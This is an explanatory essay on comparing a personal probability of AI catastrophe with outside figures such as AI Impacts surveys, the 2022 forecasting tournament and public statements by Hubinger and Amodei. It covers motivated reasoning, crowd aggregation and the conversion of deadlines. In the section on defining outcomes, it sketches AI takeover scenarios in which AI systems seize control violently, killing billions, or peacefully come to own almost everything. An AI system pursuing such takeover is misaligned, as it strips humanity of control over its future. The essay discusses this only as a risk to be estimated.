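# Using Expert Surveys, Forecasting Tournaments and Prediction Markets to Check a Personal Estimate of AI Catastrophe

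## Private catastrophe estimates, outside forecasts and motivated drift

A private estimate is the probability that one person gives to a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. It is informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom", a term that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls suddenly mainstream. Some people use it to mean the death of every human, and others a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which researchers call disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, asks about a more exact outcome, an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. An invented reader who uses that definition gives such a catastrophe a 20% chance by the year 2100. She works outside the field and based her estimate on some articles, a podcast or two and a sense of how worried the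 people in them seemed.

In September 2026, many people saw an estimate of this kind in the news. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Other leading researchers backed the warning, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

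Two therapists who treat anxiety told CBS News, in *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), that more of their clients now worry about AI. The same report cites a survey in which the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Much of that worry concerns jobs and privacy, but catastrophe estimates also come up in ordinary decisions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) opens with the question of why anyone would still pay into a pension. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, the podcaster Shapira collects his guests' p(doom) and then discusses whether to have children. Someone making choices like these has good reason to check whether a personal estimate of, say, 20% is sensible or just the result of a bad month.

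She cannot settle it by asking an expert, because experts disagree. Hanania, a commentator writing as an outsider, points to a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of the researchers' answers ran from 1% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, thinks 10% is "not unreasonable" and adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. She can, however, compare her number with an outside figure, meaning a published probability from a group of forecasters or experts, a market, or an automated system.

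### Motivated drift

Motivated drift is a change in a private estimate that comes from what a person wants or fears to be true, without new evidence. Someone who wants the world to go on may lower her estimate from 20% to 10% over a few months without having learned anything new. Her estimate can also rise because her friends or the people she follows online treat high numbers as serious and low ones as naive.

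The psychology behind this drift is old and fairly well supported, at least when the estimate drifts downward. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the research and defined motivation as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning comes out. Kunda argued that people usually search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, rather than simply deciding to believe it. Because the facts and rules they find are real, they feel objective throughout.

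*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) demonstrates motivated reasoning with a four-card logic puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces read E, K, 4 and 7. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel is backed by an even number. The right answer is E and 7, since only those two could break the rule. Typically about a fifth of people get it right. Most miss the 7, because they look for cards that would confirm the rule.

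The experimenters gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about their emotions and let each see whether they scored high or low on "emotional lability". They then randomly assigned each student to test one of two claims about a group of monks and rabbis: that everyone low in emotional lability had died early, or that everyone high in it had. The claim therefore implied an early death for some of the students but not for the rest. Each student saw four cards, which stood for four of the dead men, and chose two to turn over. Of the students whom the claim threatened, 46% picked the two cards that could disprove it, compared with 10% of the others. (These percentages work out to 11 of 24 and 2 of 20.) A second experiment, which used an unpleasant stereotype in place of early death, had a similar result.

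The threatened students reasoned better because wanting the claim to be false made them look for the card that could disprove it. Dawson and colleagues describe this as a difference in standards. People in effect ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one, and they nearly always find some evidence for the first and some flaw in the second. A reader may therefore seem to judge each article fairly and still end up with a biased estimate. Suppose she would like her 20% to be 5%. She readily accepts the optimists' argument that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, then finds three weak steps in an essay on how an AI might get round that.

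The experiment had a small sample, and testing a rule differs considerably from holding a probability for years. But it does answer the standard objection to this literature, which Kunda takes seriously, that people reject unwelcome claims because of their prior beliefs and not their wishes. Chance decided which students faced the threatening claim, and neither the claim alone nor the students' emotional type alone made any difference to their success. Larger studies point in the same direction. The psychologist Stewart-Williams summarises five experiments by Cory Clark and colleagues, with 7,040 participants in total, that document how people dismiss scientific findings they dislike.

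Kunda also found that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. On most everyday questions, the facts limit what people can justify. They do so much less for AI catastrophe, because nobody has outcomes to check against and a determined person can find articulate arguments for both 1% and 90%. This is an inference from Kunda's account, which predates the debate about AI catastrophe, but it suggests that private estimates of this risk can drift unusually far.

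Evidence for socially rewarded dread is weaker. Harford argues that people often make forecasts to win attention or build a reputation, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that grave AI predictions may be partly a marketing strategy for some people. Both are discussing public statements, and neither offers experimental evidence. Still, the wish to agree with one's circle concerns the outcome of one's reasoning, so it fits Kunda's definition as much as the wish to survive does.

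Fear can also make people take in more bad news when they revise an estimate. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, asked people how likely 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud, were to happen to them. After each answer, participants saw the real rate for people like them, and later they estimated again. This closely resembles checking a private estimate of AI catastrophe against an outside forecast. Sixteen participants did the task in a calm state, and their revisions tracked good news (a rate lower than they had feared) more closely than bad news. Another 19 did it while expecting to have to give a speech on camera before a panel of judges. This group did not favour good news, because they took in more of the bad news.

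The anxious group seemed to handle the figures more even-handedly, which is a reason not to assume that a frightened person's estimate is too high. But the speech had no bearing on their risk of burglary, so the same statistics moved people differently because of an irrelevant worry. The samples are small (the second experiment had 28 firefighters), and Shah and colleagues have disputed whether the tilt towards good news exists at all, though *Optimistic update bias holds firm* reports that it survived three tests based on their criticisms. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* later applied the procedure to a shared danger instead of personal misfortunes. It showed participants scientific projections for 20 harms from climate change, and linked an optimistic lean in their revisions to less pro-environmental behaviour later on.

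### Why a pooled forecast can help

The first advantage of an outside figure is that it comes from people who do not share the reader's wishes. They may have wishes of their own, but the median answer of a hundred strangers does not fall because the reader has just had a baby or rise because her friends are frightened.

The second advantage comes from pooling. Individual forecasters err in different directions, and when someone averages their answers part of the error cancels. The *diversity prediction theorem* makes this exact. Write $x_i$ for each of $n$ guesses, $c$ for their mean and $\theta$ for the true value. Then

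$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. Variance cannot be negative, so by this measure the average guess is never worse than the individual guesses are on average.

Suppose two people guess a party's share of the vote, which turns out to be 20%. One guesses 10% and the other 40%, so their squared errors are 100 and 400, an average of 250. The variance of their guesses around the mean of 25% is 225. Subtracting this from 250 leaves 25, the squared error of the mean, so the mean misses by 5 points. Now suppose both had read the same misleading poll and each guessed 20 points higher, at 30% and 60%. The variance is still 225, but the average squared error is 850, which leaves 625, so the mean misses by 25 points. Averaging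 the guesses reduced the squared error by 225 in both cases, but it did not reduce the 20-point error that the poll added to both guesses.

So the first condition is independence, meaning that one person's estimate does not influence another's. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), a literature review, describes experiments by Lorenz and colleagues in which even minor social influence damaged a crowd's judgment by moving the guesses closer together without moving them closer to the truth. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) adds that the net effect depends on how varied and how wrong the crowd's initial guesses were. People who forecast AI risk read many of the same essays and know one another's numbers, so a hundred of them probably amount to considerably fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

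The second condition is that the forecasters have some skill. If their answers bear no relation to what happens, averaging them gives a stable number that carries no information. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) measures skill as the correlation between a judge's predictions and the outcomes. It calls a crowd wise if the crowd's pooled judgment has a smaller expected squared error than a member drawn at random, which is a modest standard. In its re-analysis of a sports betting experiment, the crowd beat the individuals even though the participants were biased and the crowd was not especially accurate. The paper also concludes that pooling is almost always better than trying to pick the single best judge, unless one can identify that person for certain. That has some bearing on a month like September 2026, when it is tempting to adopt the number of whoever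 sounds most authoritative.

Researchers disagree about how far individual errors cancel when forecasts are pooled. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) notes that real judgments tend to be lopsided, a sign of shared bias, and argues that cancellation cannot be the general explanation of why crowds do well. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested several explanations, including an appeal to the diversity theorem, and found that the data supported none of them. The theorem is an algebraic result, so data cannot refute it, but it guarantees only that a pooled forecast is no worse than its typical contributor. The pooled forecast can still be badly wrong.

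### Who produces the outside figures

Superforecasters are people selected for their measured accuracy in forecasting short-run questions. The idea came from the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed that expert predictions were often too vague to score and insisted that each have a defined outcome and a deadline. Domain experts are selected for their knowledge of a subject, such as AI research or AI policy, and most have no scored forecasting record.

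An aggregate is one number computed from many forecasts. It is usually the median, the middle answer when all of them stand in order, because a single reply of 100% can drag a mean upward and will barely shift a median. (The theorem above concerns means; medians come with no such exact guarantee.)

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same defined questions over the same period. The most relevant one here is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants included superforecasters and domain experts. The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a far lower probability than the experts did. In a standing panel, the same group answers questions repeatedly. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and trades at 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%. The newest kind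 of source is automated. Harford describes one example, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of various sizes.

### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing small probabilities with large ones, so forecasting researchers often convert them to log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The reader's 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so hers are ln 0.25, about −1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

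On the log-odds scale, a given piece of evidence moves everyone the same distance. If the reader learns something that is twice as likely to turn up in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, doubles her odds from 0.25 to 0.5. Her probability rises from 20% to 33%, and her log-odds rise by 0.69, to about −0.69. A sceptic who began at 1% and accepts the same evidence goes only to about 2%, but his log-odds also rise by 0.69. Her estimate rose by about thirteen times as many percentage points as his, although both gave the evidence the same weight.

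### Checking a level and checking a change

A reader can use outside figures to check both the level of her estimate and changes in it. If her estimate is 20%, she can see how close that is to what other informed people give. If it rises from 20% to 33% over a month, she has doubled her odds, and she can check whether the outside figures moved over the same period.

A level check requires that the forecasters answered the same question as the reader and that their answer deserves some trust, which is a problem when superforecasters and domain experts sit so far apart. A change check requires less. If a group's log-odds are always too low by the same amount, that error cancels when the reader subtracts the earlier forecast from the later one. Two groups that disagree about the level can therefore both be usable for checking the change.

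The source's lean does have to stay fixed, though, and the source must have asked similar people the same question at both dates. It must also publish often enough, since a survey that comes out every year or two cannot show what happened in one month. Even if the outside figure has not changed, the reader's estimate may not have drifted, because she may have read an important report that the forecasters had not yet seen when they answered. But the comparison gives her a reason to ask what she learned that month that justified doubling the odds, which she probably would not have asked otherwise.

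## Putting the private estimate and the outside figure on the same question

The reader can compare her 20% with somebody else's number only if both answer the same question, so the first step is to write hers out in full, with an outcome, a cause, a deadline and any conditions. Her full question is "What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, an event caused by AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, whatever governments and companies do in the meantime?" The last clause makes the question unconditional, so her number has to cover futures in which governments regulate AI heavily as well as futures in which they do nothing.

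The reader won't learn anything new about AI by wording the question carefully, but until she does, she can't tell whether her hunch and someone else's disagree. That is a reason to do it despite the objection in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that no better method would help, since there are no data to put into it.

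### The outcome and the cause

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use. The 2022 tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. AI catastrophe, the outcome in the reader's question, is much broader, and disempowerment requires no deaths. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has combined extinction and disempowerment in some of its questions.

A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, also used a combined outcome. It defined "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". The collapse had to start before 2100 and, for at least a million years, keep either the world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below 1 million. World output in 2022 was around $100 trillion, so the economic test requires a fall of about 99%.

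To see how much the choice matters, suppose our hypothetical reader bases her 20% on the following invented estimates. She gives a 24% chance to AI systems taking permanent control of the world by 2100. That includes 4% for outcomes in which fewer than 5,000 people survive, 2% for those in which more survive but humanity never recovers, 10% for those in which more than a tenth of humanity dies but a great many people survive, and 8% for those without mass death. Separately, she gives 4% to a human group using AI to make something like a pathogen that kills more than a tenth of the population, after which people recover and remain in charge.

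| Outcome | What counts | Her probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 4% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | The above, or a million years below 1 million people or $1 trillion a year | 6% |
| AI catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 20% |
| Disempowerment | Humans permanently lose control, with or without mass death | 24% |

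All four numbers describe the same belief. Her odds of disempowerment are about 7.6 times her odds of extinction, which is almost the effect of three pieces of evidence that each double the odds. The tournament's superforecasters showed a similar kind of gap, giving AI catastrophe more than five times the probability they gave AI extinction.

The 6% in the table is the oddest of the four figures, because it may leave out most of what people mean by doom even though it sounds as if it covers nearly all of it. One critic of the study objected that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. (The reader's numbers have the same ratio, 6% out of 24%.) In a typical takeover, he expected the economy to grow enormously, because AI systems would be running it, and whoever held power to keep some humans around. AI systems might seize control violently,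 kill billions of people and leave the survivors a tiny share of a vastly larger economy. Or they might gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything without killing anyone. Humanity would lose control of its future in both cases, but a forecaster who was certain of such a takeover could still honestly answer 0%, because world output would never fall near $1 trillion and the population would never fall below 1 million.

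The institute had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of existential catastrophe, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It chose a narrower one because, after several interviews with experts, it could not write satisfactory criteria for deciding whether that potential had been destroyed. Its advisers who were worried about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. The critic suggested testing for disempowerment instead, by asking whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. A member of the research team called this a helpful direction for later questions.

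He also granted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful cases are, since everyone alive might still live a full and comfortable life. The reader has to decide for herself whether a comfortable loss of control is a catastrophe, because no forecaster can tell her. If she thinks it is, an outside figure for mass death leaves out part of what she fears, 8 percentage points by her own numbers.

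The deaths also have to come quickly enough. Suppose AI systems gradually took over land and food production, hardly any children were born, and 8% of the remaining people died every five years. By 2100 the population would be about 70% smaller, but the death toll would never reach a tenth of the population within five years. This future would not count as an AI catastrophe under the reader's definition, even though it is worse than many that would.

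The two figures also need to cover the same causes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people weaponising very powerful AI, and people losing control of it. The reader's 20% includes both. If an outside question counts only loss of control, she needs to subtract her 4% for a human group with a pathogen and compare the remaining 16%.

The same article has a chart that could easily mislead her, because the experts surveyed were very probably thinking of a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than 800 million deaths. The chart gives their estimates, collected by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, of the likelihood of AI-related "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 if things go on as they are. The 21% for cyberattacks and weapons seems to confirm her 20%. But false information gets 12.8%, and it is hard to believe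 that the experts saw a one-in-eight chance of it killing 800 million people by 2030.

### How public figures lose their terms

Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate specified most of its terms when he gave it. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes him as adding, after he wrote that AI could kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The outcome is therefore extinction, the cause is AI, and the deadline is September 2036. He stated no condition. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he rated the risk from today's models as low.

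Press coverage soon changed the deadline. Shendruk quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives "by 2030" as the deadline for the same 10%, and The Irish Times put "by 2030" in the title of its column about pensions. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade", while the article itself has "within the next decade". The headline and description of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* give no deadline. The confusion most likely came from Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which that day's coverage set beside Hubinger's. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" but gave no percentage, so readers who came across the story second-hand got Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date.

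At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't specify an outcome, a deadline or any conditions. The two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a future that is mediocre or merely quite bad. This suggests he was roughly dividing possible futures into good and bad, with extinction included in the bad ones.

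In the same article, Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and others read his answer that way. Windows Central reported it as a 25% chance "of AI dooming us all". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) keeps his wording but sets it beside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, as if the two measured the same thing. Scribner's version, a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", is closer to what he said. The extinction reading has some basis, since he was asked about doom, but his answer can't be used as an outside figure for either extinction or AI catastrophe.

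A year later Amodei backed away from such figures. Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him how likely AI was to kill all humans. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Amodei said that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express some chance of things going wrong, but that it was more illuminating to break them down by path. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports the same answer, in which the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path and could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. He gave no date, but the International Business Times headline describes him as fearing a threat to humanity "this decade".

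One could take this as a politician's way of avoiding the question, and in part it may be. It is also correct about probability. Write $w$ for the chance that the world takes the safer path, and $p_s$ and $p_d$ for the chances of catastrophe on the safer and the more dangerous path. Then the unconditional probability is

$$P = w\,p_s + (1-w)\,p_d$$

Suppose the reader thinks the risk by 2100 is 5% if the leading companies and governments coordinate well and 30% if they do not, and gives good coordination a 40% chance. Her unconditional estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. If news of a serious agreement then raises her estimate of the chance of good coordination to 60%, her unconditional estimate falls to 15%, although her view of the technology hasn't changed.

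Conditional figures cause a different mistake. Some questions ask for the probability of disaster given that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, arrives by some date. If the reader gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible without it, her 20% estimate becomes 25% if AGI arrives. Somebody who answered such a question with 25% would agree with her but seem a little more worried.

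### Changing the deadline

Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and the reader's covers the 74 years to 2100. The usual way to convert one into the other assumes that the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance of disaster in ten years is a 90% chance of getting through them. The years to 2100 make up 7.4 such decades, so the chance of getting through all of them is $0.9^{7.4}$, about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of disaster. In general, if $P_{10}$ is the probability over ten years, the probability over $T$ years is

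$$P_T = 1-(1-P_{10})^{T/10}$$

Multiplying 10% by 7.4 gives 74%, which is too high because it counts disasters in later decades even in futures where one has already happened. A 10% risk per decade corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1.05%.

The formula also shows that the mistaken date, "by 2030", more than doubles the ten-year risk implied by Hubinger's claim. His post came about 4.3 years before the end of 2030, and a 10% risk over that time, continued at the same rate, comes to about 22% over ten years.

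Constant yearly risk is a reasonable assumption for asteroid impacts but a poor one for AI. Hubinger thinks that today's models pose little risk and that the danger lies in future systems far more capable than people, which implies that the risk is lower this year than in some later year. Many who share his worry expect the danger to be concentrated in the period when such systems first appear. If that period goes well, humans may have learned to control the systems, or the systems may be reliably on their side, and the yearly risk drops. If it goes badly, the catastrophe will already have happened, so later decades add nothing to the total risk.

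A better model for that belief has two parts. Let $F(T)$ be the probability that the transition happens within $T$ years and $q$ the chance that it ends in disaster when it does. Then

$$P_T = q\,F(T)$$

Two people can both put the risk over the next ten years at 10% and still disagree about the risk by 2100. Suppose the first gives the transition a 60% chance of happening by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2100. Then $q$ is 10/60, or about 17%, and the risk by 2100 is 0.9 × 17% = 15%. If the second gives the transition only a 20% chance by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100, $q$ is 10/20, or 50%, and the risk by 2100 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The first person expects the transition sooner and is fairly hopeful about it, while the second thinks it is as likely as not to end in disaster.

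So Hubinger's "more than 10%" corresponds to something like 15%, 40% or 54% by 2100, depending on beliefs he did not mention in his post. The only certain conclusion is that his figure for 2100 can't be lower than his figure for 2036. The transition model is too simple, because a transition that goes well might leave many people with dangerous tools, and a smaller yearly risk of misuse would then continue.

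The same difficulty arises if the reader converts her own 20% by 2100 into a ten-year figure. Constant risk gives 3%, the beliefs of the person who expects the transition soon give 13%, and those of the person who expects it later give 5%. She shouldn't let a formula choose among these, because she knows roughly when she expects the dangerous period to come and can estimate a second probability, for catastrophe by 2036, directly. She needs both estimates because public statements by people in the industry tend to use short deadlines, while the forecasting studies mostly run to 2100.

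### Percentages or odds

People can give very different probabilities for the same question depending on the format in which they are asked to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by asking members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100, and published the result in 2023 along with its report on the 2022 tournament. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave the odds of some other events as examples, such as a lightning strike, the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

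The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result can't show which mattered more. Either could plausibly explain the difference. People filling in a percentage tend to think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is a very large probability for human extinction. Comparing extinction to lightning strikes may make it look like a freak accident, so people pick a number suited to one. Most respondents probably had no settled number and were led to a different one by each version of the question, so neither median is strong evidence of what the public really believes.

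A researcher at the institute has since argued, in reply to a critic who cited this result, that it reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities and is weaker evidence about the effects of wording in general. That seems fair, and it means the reader's 4% for extinction is less reliable than her 20% for catastrophe. The experiment also doesn't show how much people who have spent months on a question would change their estimates. But the reader hasn't done that. She took her number from articles and podcasts, nearly all of which use percentages and mention figures of about 10% or more.

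She can test her number by writing it in the other format. Twenty per cent is 1 in 5, slightly likelier than rolling a six with one die. Four per cent is 1 in 25, which lies between the chance of four heads in a row (1 in 16) and of five (1 in 32). If 4% seems modest to her and 1 in 25 seems alarming, she hasn't yet settled on an estimate. Her comparisons should include rarer events too, because comparing only with dice and coins steers people towards large numbers, just as comparing only with lightning strikes steers them towards small ones. Once she has settled on a number, she should always record it in the same format, because a change of format might later be mistaken for a change in her estimate.

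### A checklist for the reader's 20%

1. Name the outcome. The reader's is more than 10% of people dying within five years. She also keeps her figures for extinction (4%) and disempowerment (24%), because many outside figures concern one of those.
2. Say which causes count. Hers include deliberate misuse by people. Without it the 20% becomes 16%.
3. Give a deadline, and estimate a second one directly. Hers is the end of 2100. She thinks that about half of the danger falls before the autumn of 2036, so her ten-year figure is 10%.
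4. State the condition. She has none, but she notes the parts: 5% with good coordination, 30% without it, and a 40% chance of getting it.
5. Write the number both ways. 20% is 1 in 5, and she still believes it.
6. Find the original wording of the outside figure and fill in the same terms. If the outcome or the deadline is missing, leave the figure out. Amodei's 25% goes for this reason.

Hubinger's figure passes the last test. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. The reader gives extinction a 4% chance by 2100 and puts half of that before 2036, so her answer to the same question is 2%, at most a fifth of his. If she had compared his 10% with her own 20% when she read the headlines in September, she might have thought she was twice as worried as he was.

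## Reading surveys of AI researchers

Evan Hubinger's 10% is one person's opinion. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers in general for their views in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. When someone says that AI researchers give extinction a 5% or 10% chance, the figure usually comes from one of these surveys.

### Who answered

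AI Impacts surveys every author it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues for AI research, rather than picking experts by reputation. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016 and 738 for 2022, when the survey covered two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and heard back from 2,778. Critics and defenders of the survey still argue about that 15% response rate.

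AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and 2,052 people (10%) replied. After AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained, about 8% of the addresses.

AI researchers know how AI systems work, but that doesn't make them good forecasters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape AI.

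### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of its main question. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes that outcome, and the third adds a 100-year deadline to the general version. In 2023, about half of the respondents got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others.

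Every respondent also answers an older question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide their probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 round, in which the medians were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from the best outcome to the worst. These add up to only 80% because the middle answer for one outcome need not come from the same person as the middle answer for another. The question also assumes that such machines will arrive, so its answers, unlike the reader's 20%, are conditional on their arrival.

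Her closest estimate to the general question is her 24% for disempowerment, which includes extinction. That estimate stops at 2100 and the question has no deadline, so her answer to it should be a little higher. But 8 of the 24 points cover futures in which humans lose control without mass death, and she may not think a comfortable version of that is "similarly severe". Without those points, she would answer 16%. So she should compare a range of about 16% to 24% with the researchers' answers and leave out her 20% for AI catastrophe.

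AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include outcomes that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, grants in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the respondents' probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in other dangers.

People who repeat the result often leave out the disempowerment half of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He also added a condition that is not in the question, "if we keep building it". If the reader took his version literally, she would compare her 4% for extinction with the 10% and think she was less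 worried than the typical researcher, although she is more worried on the question the researchers answered.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In the 2023 round, 1,321 people answered the general version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, Portfolio reports. Journalists sometimes confuse the median with the mean, as IFLScience did when it called the 5% a mean.

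The gap arises because the answers are lopsided. An answer can be at most 10 points below a median of 10%, but it can be 90 points above it, and some are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 AI models the same question, reports that the researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%.

A made-up example with ten researchers shows the same pattern. Suppose they answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 50% and 65%. The median is 10% and the mean is 18.2%. The two highest answers account for 63% of the mean. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 65%, the mean would rise to 21.2% and the median would stay at 10%.

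Averaging the log-odds instead is impossible because one person answered 0%, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. An analyst could replace the 0% with a tiny number, but the result depends on which one. One in a thousand gives a pooled probability of about 7%, and one in a million gives about 4%. The analyst's guess about what one respondent meant by zero could therefore change the result by nearly half.

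The median is better than the mean for checking a personal estimate because a few extreme answers change it less. It is also easy to interpret, since about half of the researchers gave that answer or a lower one. A reader who trusted all the researchers equally and had no idea which of them was right would instead adopt the mean of their answers, including the extreme ones.

The quartiles are even more useful. Portfolio reports that, across the three versions combined, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%. This fits the range of 1% to 25% that Hanania quoted for the middle half of the answers. A reader who answers 24% is more worried than roughly three-quarters of the researchers. At 16% she is still above the median, but her answer is not unusual.

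### The rise from 5% to 10%

The median doubled between the autumn of 2023 and December 2024, a factor of 2.1 in odds. A change that large seems like it could justify revising a private estimate, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, a factor of about 1.2 in odds.

The mean is probably a better guide than the median to how much opinion changed. Respondents mostly give round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%. If 49% of respondents give 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, and if 51% do, it is 10%. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51% across the three versions. It therefore rose by at most 13 points, and possibly by much less.

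Before that, the researchers' answers had barely changed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5% for the "extremely bad" outcome, the same as in 2016, and the median was 5% again in 2023. Over the same years, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years closer, from 2061 to 2047, and by the 2024 round it had reached 2042. The 5% median may have stayed the same because most researchers think the date has no bearing on how things turn out. Or 5% may simply be what many people write when they mean "unlikely, but not absurd", in which case opinion could have changed a good deal without moving the median.

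### Objections to the survey

Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Grace replies that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw no systematic difference in the response rate.

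She concedes that AI safety researchers probably answer more often than others. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and that group presumably includes the safety researchers. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about those effects only "a little" or "very little". People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to have answered a survey because of it.

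The median stays the same when everyone who has thought hard about the question is excluded, which answers the charge of bias rather well. But this also makes the median less useful for checking a personal estimate, because much of it comes from people giving a first impression. A pooled forecast needs contributors with some skill, and these respondents had discussed the topic a few times at most.

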